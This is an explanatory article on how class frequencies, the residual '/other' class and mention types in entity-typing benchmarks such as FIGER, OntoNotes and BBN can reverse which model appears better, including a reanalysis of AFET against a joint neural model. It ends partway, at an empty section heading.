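# How label distribution and mention types in benchmark datasets affect claims that one model beats another

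## The tasks, the datasets and the scores

Entity-centred information extraction is the branch of natural language processing that finds references to people, organisations, places and other things in text and works out what they refer to. Question answering, relation extraction (finding facts such as who works for whom) and the building of knowledge bases all use it. Researchers compare systems on benchmark datasets, collections of text in which annotators have marked the right answers, and they usually accept a new system if it scores higher than older ones on two or three of these datasets. But the system that leads on one dataset often trails on another. This may reflect differences between the models, but it may also reflect differences in what the datasets contain and what their annotators marked.

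### Mentions

The Linguistic Data Consortium's *EDT and Metonymy Annotation Guidelines* (2003) were written for annotators in the Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) research programme. They define an entity as an object or set of objects in the world, and a mention as a reference to an entity. Mentions come in three kinds. In "Barack Obama phoned the director after she won", "Barack Obama" is a named mention, "the director" is a nominal mention and "she" is a pronominal mention. The last two most naturally refer to the same person.

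A mention's type depends on its head word. "The president of Ford" is a nominal mention because its head is the common noun "president", even though it contains a named mention, "Ford". The ACE rulebook groups phrases without a head noun, such as "five of the analysts", with pronouns.

### Four tasks

In named entity recognition, a system finds mentions, normally names, and gives each a type from a short list. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses two standard datasets, CoNLL2003, which has four types, and OntoNotes 5.0, which has eighteen. Under the usual scoring, a prediction counts only if its start, end and type are all correct. For the sentence about Obama, a recogniser that looks for names should return only "Barack Obama: person".

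In fine-grained entity typing, a system normally receives a mention that is already marked and chooses the types that fit it in context. The list of types is much longer than in ordinary named entity recognition, and a mention may have several. Ling and Weld (2012), in *Fine-Grained Entity Recognition*, give the example of Monopoly, which is both a game and a product. Their system, FIGER, found mentions and then typed them. Its loose macro-F1 (defined below) was 0.617 when it had to find the mentions itself and 0.699 when they were already marked, so a typing score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the system had to find the mentions. Dai and Zeng (2023), in *From Ultra-Fine to Fine*, distinguish two forms of the task. Fine-grained typing uses a type list designed by experts, usually as a hierarchy with entries such as /other/product/car. Ultra-fine typing uses ordinary words and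 phrases as types, such as "victim" and "passenger", which describe a role in one sentence rather than a lasting property.

Coreference resolution groups the mentions that refer to the same thing. Under the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Co-reference Guidelines* for the OntoNotes corpus, annotators link all specific mentions of the same entity or event in a text. A correct system would put "the director" and "she" in one group and leave "Barack Obama" out of it. Types may help a system form these groups, but its output has no type labels.

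Entity linking connects a mention to an entry in a knowledge base or encyclopedia. The research institute FBK built an entity linking dataset, ACEtoWiki, by adding Wikipedia links to the English ACE 2005 corpus. That corpus marks named, nominal and pronominal mentions, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Annotation Tasks and Specifications*, but ACEtoWiki covers only named and nominal ones. The name "George Bush" links to the page on George W. Bush. A common noun links to a page on the relevant sense of the word, so the link for "the director" would explain what a director is but not identify the person mentioned.

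### The entity-typing datasets

Four datasets recur in the literature on typing. Ling and Weld's dataset, named after their system, uses 112 types derived from Freebase, a collaborative knowledge base. Its training sentences come from Wikipedia and its test sentences from 18 news reports, some of them from a student newspaper and from magazines on photography and veterinary medicine.

*Context-Dependent Fine-Grained Entity Type Tagging* (Gillick, Lazic and colleagues, 2014) rearranged that type list into a three-level hierarchy and applied it to news documents from OntoNotes. Annotators were to assign only types that a reader could deduce from the context or from common knowledge (for example, that San Francisco is a city), and to use the parent type when in doubt. Six people labelled each document independently, and only labels chosen by at least two of them were kept, which removed about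 a quarter of the labels. Measured against the remaining labels, the average annotator reached an F1 of 0.96 on the top level of the hierarchy, 0.83 on the second and 0.78 on the third.

The oldest of the four datasets grew out of work on question answering. *Annotation Guidelines for Answer Types* (Brunstein, 2002), written for BBN Technologies, defines 29 categories of possible answers, some with subtypes. *BBN Pronoun Coreference and Entity Type Corpus* (Weischedel and Brunstein, 2005) contains about 2,300 documents annotated by hand along similar lines. The annotations cover names, common nouns and numeric expressions such as dates and sums of money. Researchers later adapted the corpus for entity typing.

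In *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing*, Choi, Levy and colleagues (2018) dropped the designed hierarchy. They showed each sentence to five crowd workers, who had to pick at least one general type and two specific ones from a vocabulary of about 10,000 noun phrases. A program added synonyms and broader terms, five other workers judged the additions, and types stayed in the final set if at least three of the five accepted them. Mentions average about five types each. The dataset is still used. In *Narrative-UFET*, Gupta, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) generated a short story around each of the dataset's 5,994 crowd-labelled mentions to test whether wider context helps.

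| Dataset | Source text | Types | Levels of hierarchy | Test mentions | Who or what made the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGER | Training: Wikipedia. Test: 18 news reports | 112 | 2 | 562 | Training: a program, from Wikipedia links and Freebase. Test: Ling and Weld, by hand |
| OntoNotes with fine types | News | 89 | 3 | 8,963 or 9,603 | Training: a program, from links to Freebase. Test: six annotators per document |
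| BBN | *Wall Street Journal* | 46, 47 or 93 | 2 | 13,187 or 13,766 | Original corpus: annotators at BBN, by hand |
| Ultra-Fine | Newswire, OntoNotes and web articles | 10,331 | None; three bins from general to ultra-fine | About 2,000 | Crowd workers, plus a large training set labelled by programs |

Some cells hold several numbers because papers report different figures for the same dataset, and so may not have used the same data. For BBN, *Fine-grained Entity Typing through Increased Discourse Context and Adaptive Classification Thresholds* (Zhang, Duh and Van Durme, 2018) lists 93 types and 13,766 test mentions, while *Fine-Grained Entity Type Classification by Jointly Learning Representations and Label Embeddings* (Abhishek, Anand and Awekar, 2017) lists 47 types and 13,187 test mentions. FIGER has 112 types, but the first paper lists 113 and the second lists 128.

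### Distant supervision

Labelling millions of mentions by hand with a hundred types is too expensive, so most typing systems learn from labels produced by a program, a technique called distant supervision. The other procedures are modelled on Ling and Weld's. Wherever a Wikipedia sentence contains a link, their program follows it to the entity's page, looks up the entity's types in Freebase, translates them into the 112-type list and attaches them to the linked words. FIGER's training set consists of two million sentences labelled this way.

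Its weakness is that the program copies every type a knowledge base lists for an entity, without checking which ones the sentence supports. Abhishek and colleagues point out that Barack Obama is a person, politician, lawyer and author, so every mention of him receives all four labels, whether the sentence concerns an election or a book. Gillick and colleagues counted 30 labels for Clint Eastwood in the knowledge base YAGO, including actor, mayor, composer and medalist, though a given news article will support only a few of them. A knowledge base can also list odd types. Ling and Weld found that Freebase listed the United States under both language and cemetery.

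How much of this automatic labelling is wrong depends on the type list and on who checks. Gillick and colleagues compared Freebase's types with their annotators' labels on the same mentions and found a recall of 80% but a precision of only 50%, meaning that half the automatic labels did not fit the context. Choi and colleagues inspected 100 examples of their own knowledge-base labels and put the precision at 77.6%. Both studies found considerable noise, though they used different type lists and different ways of judging.

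One of Gillick and colleagues' pruning rules deletes sibling types whenever an entity has several, so Obama is labelled only "person" even in a sentence about the presidency. The system must then learn the "politician" type from people such as mayors and governors, who have fewer other types listed. With this rule and two others, F1 on the hand-labelled mentions rose from 62.0 to 70.0, although the training set shrank from 8.58 to 5.08 million examples.

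Choi and colleagues added a source of labels that does depend on the text, the head word of the mention. For example, "the incumbent chairman of the African Union" gets the type "chairman". This doesn't work for pronouns, which contain no word that names a type.

### How the scores work

All the scores start from three counts. A true positive (TP) is a predicted label that is correct, a false positive (FP) is a predicted label that is wrong, and a false negative (FN) is a true label that the system missed. Then:

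- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The standard score in named entity recognition is micro-F1. *Span-Oriented Information Extraction* (2024) describes computing it by counting true positives, false positives and false negatives for each class, adding up the counts over all classes, and calculating precision and recall from the totals. A class with a thousand mentions therefore affects the score far more than a class with ten.

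For typing, we must also decide how to score partly correct answers, because a mention can have several types and a system may get only some of them right. Ling and Weld proposed three scores that have become the convention. In the formulas below, N is the number of mentions, Tᵢ is the set of true types of mention i, Yᵢ is the set of predicted types, Yᵢ ∩ Tᵢ is the set of types in both, and bars give the size of a set. The formulas assume that the mentions are given in advance.

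- Strict accuracy = (number of mentions for which Yᵢ = Tᵢ) / N
- Loose macro precision = (1/N) × Σᵢ ( |Yᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Yᵢ| )
- Loose macro recall = (1/N) × Σᵢ ( |Yᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Tᵢ| )
- Micro precision = Σᵢ |Yᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / Σᵢ |Yᵢ|
- Micro recall = Σᵢ |Yᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / Σᵢ |Tᵢ|

Loose macro-F1 and micro-F1 are each the harmonic mean of the corresponding precision and recall. Micro-F1 (Ling and Weld's "loose micro") is the same quantity as in entity recognition, because counting the correct labels mention by mention gives the same total as counting them class by class.

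Class-averaged F1 is a fourth score, and typing papers seldom report it. With C classes, and counts taken separately for each class c:

- Class-averaged F1 = (1/C) × Σc ( 2TPc / (2TPc + FPc + FNc) )

A toy test set illustrates the differences. It contains the sentence about Obama and "Toyota denied the rumour", and uses five types. The last column gives the number of correct, predicted and true labels for each mention.

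| Mention | True types | Predicted types | Correct / predicted / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | person, person/politician | person, person/politician | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| the director | person, person/artist | person | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| she | person, person/artist | person | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Toyota | organization | other | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| the rumour | other | other | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Two of the five predicted sets match exactly, so strict accuracy is 2/5 = 0.40. Loose macro precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.80 and loose macro recall is (1 + ½ + ½ + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.60, which gives a loose macro-F1 of 0.686. Pooling the labels gives 6 predicted, 8 true and 5 correct, so micro precision is 5/6 = 0.833, micro recall is 5/8 = 0.625 and micro-F1 is 0.714. By class, "person" and "person/politician" each have an F1 of 1. "Other" has one correct prediction and one false positive, so its F1 is 0.667. "Person/artist"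 and "organization" each get 0 because the system never predicted them. The class average, the mean of these five F1 scores, is 0.533.

The word "macro" usually means different things in entity recognition and entity typing. In entity recognition it usually refers to the average over classes, with each class weighted equally. *CardioLM* (2026), which presents language models for cardiology, uses it in that sense, as does *Fine-Grained Named Entity Recognition using ELMo and Wikidata* (2019). In entity typing, "macro-F1" almost always refers to Ling and Weld's loose macro score, which averages over mentions, so a rare class has little effect on it. Suppose the toy test set contained 95 further mentions like "the rumour", all of type "other" and all predicted correctly. Loose macro-F1 would rise from 0.686 to 0.985 and micro-F1 from 0.714 to 0.980, although the system still could not recognise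 any artist or organisation. Class-averaged F1 would rise only from 0.533 to 0.599.

Published results reflect this definition. Dai and Zeng tested three systems on Few-NERD, a dataset with 66 types in which each mention has just one fine-grained type. For each system, the micro-F1 and macro-F1 are identical to the second decimal (39.22, 69.54 and 71.88). An average over mentions always equals the pooled score when all mentions have the same number of true labels and the same number of predicted ones, but an average over the 66 types would be unlikely to match it for all three systems.

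The winner on a single dataset can depend on which score a paper puts first. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on BBN, an earlier label-embedding system by Ma and others leads on strict accuracy, by 70.43 to 60.87. Zhang and colleagues' system leads on loose macro-F1, by 77.75 to 75.78, and narrowly on micro-F1, by 76.94 to 76.50. Both results can hold because strict accuracy gives no credit for a predicted set of labels that is nearly right, while the other two scores give partial credit.

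### What it means to beat another model

When a paper reports that model A beats model B, the result shows only that A scored higher on these mentions, with these labels and under this metric, but readers conclude that A is better at the task. A claim that A is superior across datasets means that the advantage comes from the model and would hold on a different test set.

The ranking of two models can change with the mix of mentions in the test set. Strict accuracy on a whole test set is the average of the accuracies on each group of mentions, weighted by the group's share. In an invented example, model A types 80% of names and 50% of pronouns correctly, while model B manages 70% and 65%. If 10% of the mentions are pronouns and the rest are names, A wins by 77.0 to 69.5. If half are pronouns, B wins by 67.5 to 65.0. If A were better on both groups, it would win on any mix of the two, so scores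 by group are more informative than the total. F1 scores are not exact weighted averages of this kind, because their denominators depend on what each system predicts, but a large group also has more influence on them.

Such reversals still occur with current methods. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B, an open language model, for entity recognition and compared it with BERT-MRC+DSC, a 2020 system built on the smaller BERT model. The newer model scored higher on CoNLL2003 (93.85 to 93.33 micro-F1) but lower on OntoNotes 5.0 (91.28 to 92.07). Each result comes from a single run and the gaps are under one point, so chance may account for some of the reversal. Zhan and colleagues' error analysis suggests that the reversal also arose partly because the language models' broad knowledge did not match the datasets' detailed annotation guidelines, which often led them to choose the wrong type.

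Four differences between datasets can upset a claim that one model beats another:

1. The label distribution differs. A model that is strong on a frequent class gains wherever that class dominates, and in FIGER and OntoNotes a handful of coarse types cover most of the labels.
2. The mix of mention kinds differs. Names carry much of their own evidence and pronouns almost none, and pronouns are far commoner in Ultra-Fine than in the other three typing datasets.
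3. The annotation conventions differ, so that the same output for the same sentence may be right under one rulebook and wrong under another.
4. The test data resemble the training data to different degrees. FIGER trains on Wikipedia and tests on news, whereas BBN draws both from a single newspaper.

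## How class frequencies reversed a ranking

In 2017 Abhishek and colleagues compared a new neural system for entity typing with AFET, which Ren and others had published the year before. The new system had the higher micro-F1 on FIGER and BBN, but AFET had the higher score on OntoNotes. The paper also gives precision and recall for the ten most frequent OntoNotes types. These figures show that AFET's lead came from the residual class "/other", which makes up more than two fifths of all the labels and was the only one of the ten on which AFET was ahead.

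### The two systems and their scores

The new system is a joint model, which learns numerical representations of mentions and types together. One neural network reads the mention letter by letter. Two others read the words of the sentence, one up to the end of the mention and the other from the start of the mention onwards. The model places the mention and all the types in the same vector space and scores how well each type matches the mention by taking their dot product. At test time it starts at the top of the type hierarchy, moves to the best-scoring type at each level and stops when the best score falls below zero.

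Both systems must handle wrong labels from distant supervision. They divide the training mentions into clean ones, whose labels lie on a single path through the hierarchy (person, artist, actor), and noisy ones, whose labels branch (artist and politician). For a clean mention, the joint model learns to score every listed type above 1 and every other type below −1. For a noisy mention, only the best-scoring listed type has to exceed 1, since the others may be wrong. AFET also treats the two groups differently, but it uses hand-designed features. It also uses label correlations, which describe which types tend to occur together in the data.

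Abhishek and colleagues ran AFET's public code on the same data as their own model. They set aside a random tenth of each test set for tuning, trained their models five times and reported the run that did best on that tenth. The table gives these results and those of Attentive, an earlier neural system by Shimaoka and others.

| Dataset | Score | AFET | Attentive | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
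| FIGER | Strict accuracy | 0.509 | 0.581 | 0.658 |
| FIGER | Loose macro-F1 | 0.689 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| FIGER | Micro-F1 | 0.653 | 0.744 | 0.774 |
| OntoNotes | Strict accuracy | 0.553 | 0.473 | 0.522 |
| OntoNotes | Loose macro-F1 | 0.712 | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| OntoNotes | Micro-F1 | 0.646 | 0.586 | 0.633 |
| BBN | Strict accuracy | 0.683 | 0.484 | 0.604 |
| BBN | Loose macro-F1 | 0.744 | 0.732 | 0.741 |
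| BBN | Micro-F1 | 0.747 | 0.724 | 0.757 |

The joint model beats AFET in micro-F1 by 0.121 on FIGER but by only 0.010 on BBN, and it trails by 0.013 on OntoNotes. On BBN it leads only in micro-F1, while AFET is ahead by 0.079 in strict accuracy and by 0.003 in loose macro-F1. The paper's abstract reports an average relative improvement of 2.69% in micro-F1 over the best earlier systems, but that average covers only FIGER and BBN.

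In the same table, Attentive and AFET also switch places. Attentive beats AFET by 0.091 in micro-F1 on FIGER but loses to it by 0.060 on OntoNotes. The cause is uncertain because the paper doesn't report Attentive's scores by type. Attentive treats every automatic label as correct, but that alone probably doesn't explain its losses, since a version of the joint model that does the same still reached 0.626 on OntoNotes and 0.752 on BBN. Attentive also trails AFET on BBN, which suggests that the large residual class in OntoNotes is not the only cause.

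### Where AFET's lead on OntoNotes comes from

These are the scores for the ten most frequent types in the OntoNotes test set. Support is the share of the test set that belongs to each type.

| Type | Support | Precision: joint model / AFET | Recall: joint model / AFET | F1: joint model / AFET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /other | 42.6% | 0.838 / 0.774 | 0.809 / 0.962 | 0.823 / **0.858** |
| /organization | 11.0% | 0.588 / 0.903 | 0.490 / 0.273 | **0.534** / 0.419 |
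| /person | 9.9% | 0.559 / 0.669 | 0.467 / 0.352 | **0.508** / 0.461 |
| /organization/company | 7.8% | 0.932 / 1.0 | 0.166 / 0.127 | **0.282** / 0.225 |
| /location | 7.5% | 0.687 / 0.787 | 0.796 / 0.609 | **0.737** / 0.687 |
| /location/country | 2.0% | 0.783 / 0.838 | 0.614 / 0.498 | **0.688** / 0.625 |
| /location/city | 1.8% | 0.919 / 0.816 | 0.610 / 0.637 | **0.733** / 0.715 |
| /organization/government, /other/legal and /person/political_figure | 2.1%, 1.8% and 1.6% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

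The joint model has the higher F1 on six types, and both systems score zero on three. Abhishek and colleagues explain one of those three, /person/political_figure, by noting that more than 85% of its mentions are noisy and that their model fails completely on such types.

AFET predicts "/other" very readily. It finds 96% of the true "/other" cases, but more than a fifth of its "/other" predictions are wrong. It rarely predicts "/organization" and is usually right when it does.

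We can compute a pooled F1 for any group of types by adding up each type's true labels, correct predictions and total predictions. Multiplying a type's support by its recall gives the number of correct predictions, and dividing that by its precision gives the total number of predictions. For example, per 100 true labels in the test set, the joint model makes 42.6 × 0.809 = 34.5 correct "/other" predictions and 34.5 / 0.838 = 41.1 "/other" predictions in total.

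| Types | True labels | Joint model: correct / predicted | AFET: correct / predicted | Joint model F1 | AFET F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /other | 42.6 | 34.5 / 41.1 | 41.0 / 52.9 | 0.823 | **0.858** |
| The other nine | 45.5 | 19.6 / 30.3 | 14.2 / 17.9 | **0.517** | 0.447 |
| All ten | 88.1 | 54.1 / 71.4 | 55.2 / 70.9 | 0.678 | **0.694** |

For every 100 labels, AFET gets 6.5 more right than the joint model on "/other" and 5.4 fewer right on the other nine types combined. That net gain of about one label in a hundred is enough for AFET to score higher overall. Without "/other", the joint model scores 0.52 and AFET scores 0.45.

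Abhishek and colleagues describe the 42.6% as a share of mentions, but it must be a share of labels. Every type in this hierarchy implies a top-level type, so every labelled mention is an organisation, a person, a location or "/other". If the supports were shares of mentions, those for the four top-level types would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 71.0%. The overall scores also support this reading. If we treat the supports as shares of all true labels and ignore predictions of types outside the table, micro-F1 is 0.631 for the joint model and 0.646 for AFET. The published figures are 0.633 and 0.646.

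The "/other" class covers an even larger share of mentions than of labels. Gillick and colleagues report 17,704 labels on 12,017 mentions, or about 1.47 labels per mention. At that rate, 100 labels belong to about 68 mentions, and "/other" applies to about 43 of them, or 63%. AFET makes 12 wrong "/other" predictions per 100 labels, and the joint model makes 6.7. AFET therefore wrongly assigns "/other" to more than 40% of the mentions that lack it, and the joint model to about a quarter. The exact percentages depend on how many mentions have two top-level types, but AFET makes this mistake 1.8 times as often regardless.

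Rounding in the published figures is too small to change either comparison. The scores for the 79 rarer types, which hold 11.9% of the labels, are unknown. A score of zero also doesn't show how often a system wrongly predicted that type. But the close match with the published totals means that these unknowns together changed the overall micro-F1 by only about 0.002. If we count the rare types' true labels and assume that neither system predicted any of those types, the scores without "/other" fall to 0.45 for the joint model and 0.38 for AFET, so the joint model still leads.

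### Label correlations as a rival explanation

Abhishek and colleagues offer a different explanation for their loss on OntoNotes. They point out that "/other" covers a mixture of things, such as products, events, art and food, and argue that AFET's use of label correlations helps with such a mixed type. (They also blame pronouns and vague common nouns, which are more frequent in OntoNotes.) Their evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributed. Ren and others had tested AFET with correlations learned from the data, with correlations derived only from the hierarchy, and with none. These are the micro-F1 scores:

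| Version of AFET | FIGER | OntoNotes | BBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations from data | 0.664 | 0.647 | 0.735 |
| Correlations from the hierarchy | 0.551 | 0.609 | 0.712 |
| No correlations | 0.654 | 0.594 | 0.716 |

Correlations from data add 0.053 to AFET's score on OntoNotes, compared with 0.010 on FIGER and 0.019 on BBN. Without them, AFET scores 0.594 on OntoNotes, below the joint model's 0.633, which is good evidence that it needed them to avoid losing there as well.

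But the ablation concerns what made AFET better on OntoNotes, while the counts by type show which labels it was better on, so the ablation is not evidence against the role of "/other". AFET loses to the joint model if either the correlations or the "/other" class is removed. Breaking the ablation down by type would show whether the correlations mainly improve results on "/other", but the published scores are totals.

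OntoNotes may not generally favour models that use label correlations. *Imposing Label-Relational Inductive Bias for Extremely Fine-Grained Entity Typing* (2019) describes a different model that learns which types occur together. The model improved on earlier results for OntoNotes, but by less than for Ultra-Fine. The paper attributes this partly to most OntoNotes examples having only one or two labels, which leaves few combinations to learn. AFET's large gain may therefore be due more to its particular way of using correlations than to the dataset.

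### Why F1 depends on class frequency

The OntoNotes result is one instance of something that affects any dataset with uneven classes. Take a single class that makes up a share *p* of the mentions. Suppose that a system finds a share *r* of the true members (its recall) and wrongly assigns the class to a share *f* of all other mentions. Then:

- precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)
- F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

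Recall is just *r*, so it does not change with the frequency of the class. Precision does change, because a rarer class has fewer members to find but more outsiders to mistake for members. Here is a system with *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 on three test sets:

| Share of the class | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

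The system's F1 on this class falls by half even though it behaves the same way on every mention of a given kind. So if two papers report different F1 scores for "person" on different datasets, the difference may come entirely from how many mentions of people each dataset contains.

Precision on a class also depends on how the remaining mentions divide among the other classes. If a system often mistakes governments for companies, its precision on "company" will be lower on a dataset with more mentions of governments, even if the share of company mentions is the same.

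Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, treats this in general terms, using a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a system gives each answer for each true class. Multiplying all the counts for one true class by the same number simulates a dataset in which that class is more or less common but the system's error rates on it stay the same. Recall and the mean of the recalls over all classes don't change, but precision, micro-F1 and class-averaged F1 do. With *n* classes, average precision can change by almost 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.9 for ten classes.

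When every mention has exactly one true and one predicted class, micro-F1 equals accuracy, which is the average of the per-class recalls weighted by class frequency. High recall on a class therefore raises micro-F1 more when that class is more frequent. In entity typing, a mention can have several labels, so micro-F1 may not equal this average exactly, but AFET's 96% recall on "/other" helps its score in much the same way.

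Class-averaged F1 does not fully solve the problem, because each class's F1 score includes precision, which depends on the class frequencies. Average recall does not have this defect, but it does not separately measure how often predictions of a given type are correct.

All of this assumes label shift, meaning that class frequencies change but the kinds of examples within each class stay the same. Opitz notes that his analysis leaves out changes in the text. FIGER and OntoNotes differ in their text and kinds of mentions as well as their class frequencies, so recall on "organization" can differ too.

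### How uneven the typing datasets are

Choi and colleagues measured how many types it takes to cover 80% of the labels in each dataset. If a mention had several types, they counted each as a fraction so that every mention had the same weight. It takes 4 types in OntoNotes, 7 in FIGER and 429 in Ultra-Fine. The 50 most frequent types in Ultra-Fine cover less than half of the data.

In OntoNotes, the deeper levels of the hierarchy have little effect on the overall score. Gillick and colleagues counted 11,909 labels at the top level, 5,209 at the second and 586 at the third. The third level, which has types such as person/artist/actor, holds about 3% of the labels, so a system that never predicted them would lose very little micro-F1.

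FIGER has 112 types, but only 43 of them occur in the 563 mentions of its test set, and only 11 of those occur more than ten times, according to *Fine-grained Entity Recognition with Reduced False Negatives and Large Type Coverage* (Abhishek, Taneja and colleagues, 2019). About 80% of the mentions are people, locations or organisations. BBN has many rare types as well. *Few-Shot Fine-Grained Entity Typing with Automatic Label Interpretation and Instance Generation* (2022), which presents a method for learning from a few examples, removed every type with fewer than five annotations in the training, validation and test sets. This left 25 of 46 types in BBN and 21 of 89 in OntoNotes.

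The 2019 paper also contains a ranking that changes when the types become more varied, though these systems find mentions rather than type them. Its new test set has 2,420 mentions annotated with 117 types, 84 of which occur more than ten times. On FIGER, the recognisers CoreNLP and NER Tagger were about level, with F1 scores of 82.4 and 82.2. On the new test set, NER Tagger led by 72.6 to 69.3. Both had been trained on the four types of CoNLL2003, and both did worse on the new test set, which contains more kinds of things that those types do not cover. But its sentences come from Wikipedia rather than from news and magazines, so the wider range of types may not be the only cause.

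#### The residual class

More than half of the mentions in the OntoNotes development set are labelled only "/other". Choi and colleagues suggest that the annotators could not find a suitable type in the list. Their best system had an F1 of 94% on these mentions and 58% on the rest. A good overall score on OntoNotes therefore depends heavily on recognising when no type in the list fits. This is useful, but the 58% matters more to someone who wants to find politicians or companies in text.

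Changes in the training data can affect this skill too. Choi and colleagues added automatically labelled examples to the OntoNotes training set and gave "/other" to those that matched no type in the OntoNotes list. About 500,000 of the examples labelled from head words received "/other", as did about 100,000 of those labelled from Wikipedia definitions. Adding only the head-word examples raised their system's micro-F1 on the development set from 59.5 to 66.9, and adding only the definition examples raised it to 63.6. The head-word examples also included more real types (1.6 million examples against 0.9 million), so we cannot tell from these totals how much of the gain came from "/other".

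People also disagree about what belongs in the residual class. The labels that Gillick and colleagues kept still included 774 disagreements about which type was right, as opposed to how specific it should be. At least 367 of these were between "other" and a company, person, location or organisation. For example, in a sentence about a hostile "predator" that might try to take over the advertising firm Saatchi & Saatchi, annotators labelled the predator both as a company and as "other". Some of AFET's wrong "/other" predictions may be for similarly ambiguous mentions.

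Ultra-Fine has no dominant residual class, but its mix of labels still affects which system looks better. Choi and colleagues sort its types into 9 general, 121 fine-grained and 10,201 ultra-fine ones. They trained one version of their system without head words and another without entity linking, which supplies labels from Wikipedia and knowledge bases. The version without head words did better on fine-grained types (F1 of 35.6 against 31.7), while the version without entity linking did better on ultra-fine types (16.0 against 8.5) and overall (30.6 against 28.2). About four of an average mention's five labels are ultra-fine, so the overall order could well be reversed on a dataset with mostly fine-grained labels.

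### Micro-F1 or class-averaged F1?

Since micro-F1 favours frequent classes, an obvious response is to give all classes equal weight. Three ways of averaging over the ten OntoNotes types give these results:

| Score over the ten types | Joint model | AFET |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 0.678 | **0.694** |
| Mean of the class F1 scores, weighted by support | **0.640** | 0.626 |
| Class-averaged F1 | **0.431** | 0.399 |

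The reversal depended on both the frequency of "/other" and the use of a score that pools all the predictions. The joint model wins on class-averaged F1, as expected, but it also wins on the support-weighted mean, which still gives "/other" almost half of the weight. AFET predicts "/other" too often and most other types too rarely. When micro-F1 pools the counts, the surplus and the shortage partly cancel out, and AFET ends up with about as many predictions as the joint model. Averaging the class scores is less favourable to AFET because predicting a class too often or too rarely lowers the F1 for that class.

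Researchers also debate the choice between these averages in other tasks. In *Why only Micro-F1?*, Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied relation classification, in which a system decides how two marked entities are related. Some relations are much more common than others in the datasets for this task. In the NYT dataset, a single relation (one place contains another) accounts for 48.3% of the test examples that express any relation. Micro-F1 estimates performance reasonably well if the test set resembles the text people will use the system on. But Harbecke and colleagues argue that rare relations are often the valuable ones, because knowledge bases already cover the common ones well.

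On the SemEval-2010 dataset, with five training runs for each system, BERT_EM beat PTR in micro-F1, by 89.1 to 88.4, but PTR beat BERT_EM in class-averaged F1, by 87.8 to 82.7. Both differences were statistically significant. On another dataset, TACRED, PTR beat a system called RECENT on both scores, by only 1.0 point in micro-F1 but by 17.2 points in class-averaged F1.

The SemEval reversal also shows the weakness of weighting all classes equally. One of the 18 scored classes has a single test example, and each class contributes up to 5.6 points to the average. If PTR got that example right and BERT_EM got it wrong, this alone would more than account for PTR's 5.1-point lead. Harbecke and colleagues acknowledge that the class has a large effect, and they propose weights between equal weighting and weighting by number of examples. In one scheme, the weight of a class is its number of examples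 raised to the power of three quarters, so a class with 256 examples counts 64 times as much as a class with one. BERT_EM leads under this scheme (88.7 to 88.1), so PTR leads only if rare classes get more weight than this.

Opitz gives an example from a 2017 competition in which 37 systems classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked them by average recall over the three classes, and two systems tied for first place with 68.1. The system in fifth place had an average recall of 66.9 but the highest accuracy, 66.4, against 65.1 and 65.8 for the winners. Its recall was also more even across the classes, at 64.0 on its weakest class, compared with about 51 for both winners on theirs. Opitz suggests that the fifth-place system might be the better choice for someone who does not know how common each class will be.

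Scores with the same name are not always calculated the same way. Even outside entity typing, "macro F1" can mean either the average of the class F1 scores or the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and the two can differ by as much as 0.5. In one competition, a team tuned its system for one version and later discovered that the organisers used another. Opitz examined 42 papers describing recent competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their score. About 74% either gave no reason for choosing the score or gave only a stock one, such as that it was standard.

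Scores that weight each class by its frequency are still the norm in much of machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to survey papers on two-class classifiers. Accuracy, one such score, was the most common, appearing in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and 61.3% of those at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

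Some newer benchmarks have moved towards class averages. *Named Clinical Entity Recognition Benchmark* (Abdul, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) ranks systems that find diseases, drugs, genes and other entities in medical text. One of its two main scores is calculated word by word and averaged over the entity types. The other is calculated on whole mentions and gives credit for partial overlaps. The systems rank differently on the two scores, although the general trends are the same. Abdul and colleagues warn that good results on common entities, such as medical conditions, can still hide poor results on rare ones, and they call for more balanced datasets.

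Class-averaged F1 would be hard to trust as the only score for entity typing. In FIGER, 32 of the 43 types in the test set occur ten times or fewer, so a few mentions would determine most of the average. An alternative is to leave out the catch-all class, as researchers in relation classification usually do. Their micro-F1 gives no credit for correct predictions of "no relation", but a system that wrongly predicts "no relation" still loses recall on the relation it missed. The comparison on the nine OntoNotes types without "/other" follows the same rule, and the joint model wins it by 0.52 to 0.45.

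## Pronouns, common nouns and types that depend on context

Abhishek and colleagues also blamed the pronouns and vague common nouns in OntoNotes for their model's defeat on that dataset. Pronouns did lower the model's score, but the test set has so few that they are unlikely to have caused the reversal alone. In Ultra-Fine, pronouns are the largest group of mentions, so how well a system handles them affects its score much more.

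### Where the evidence for a type lies

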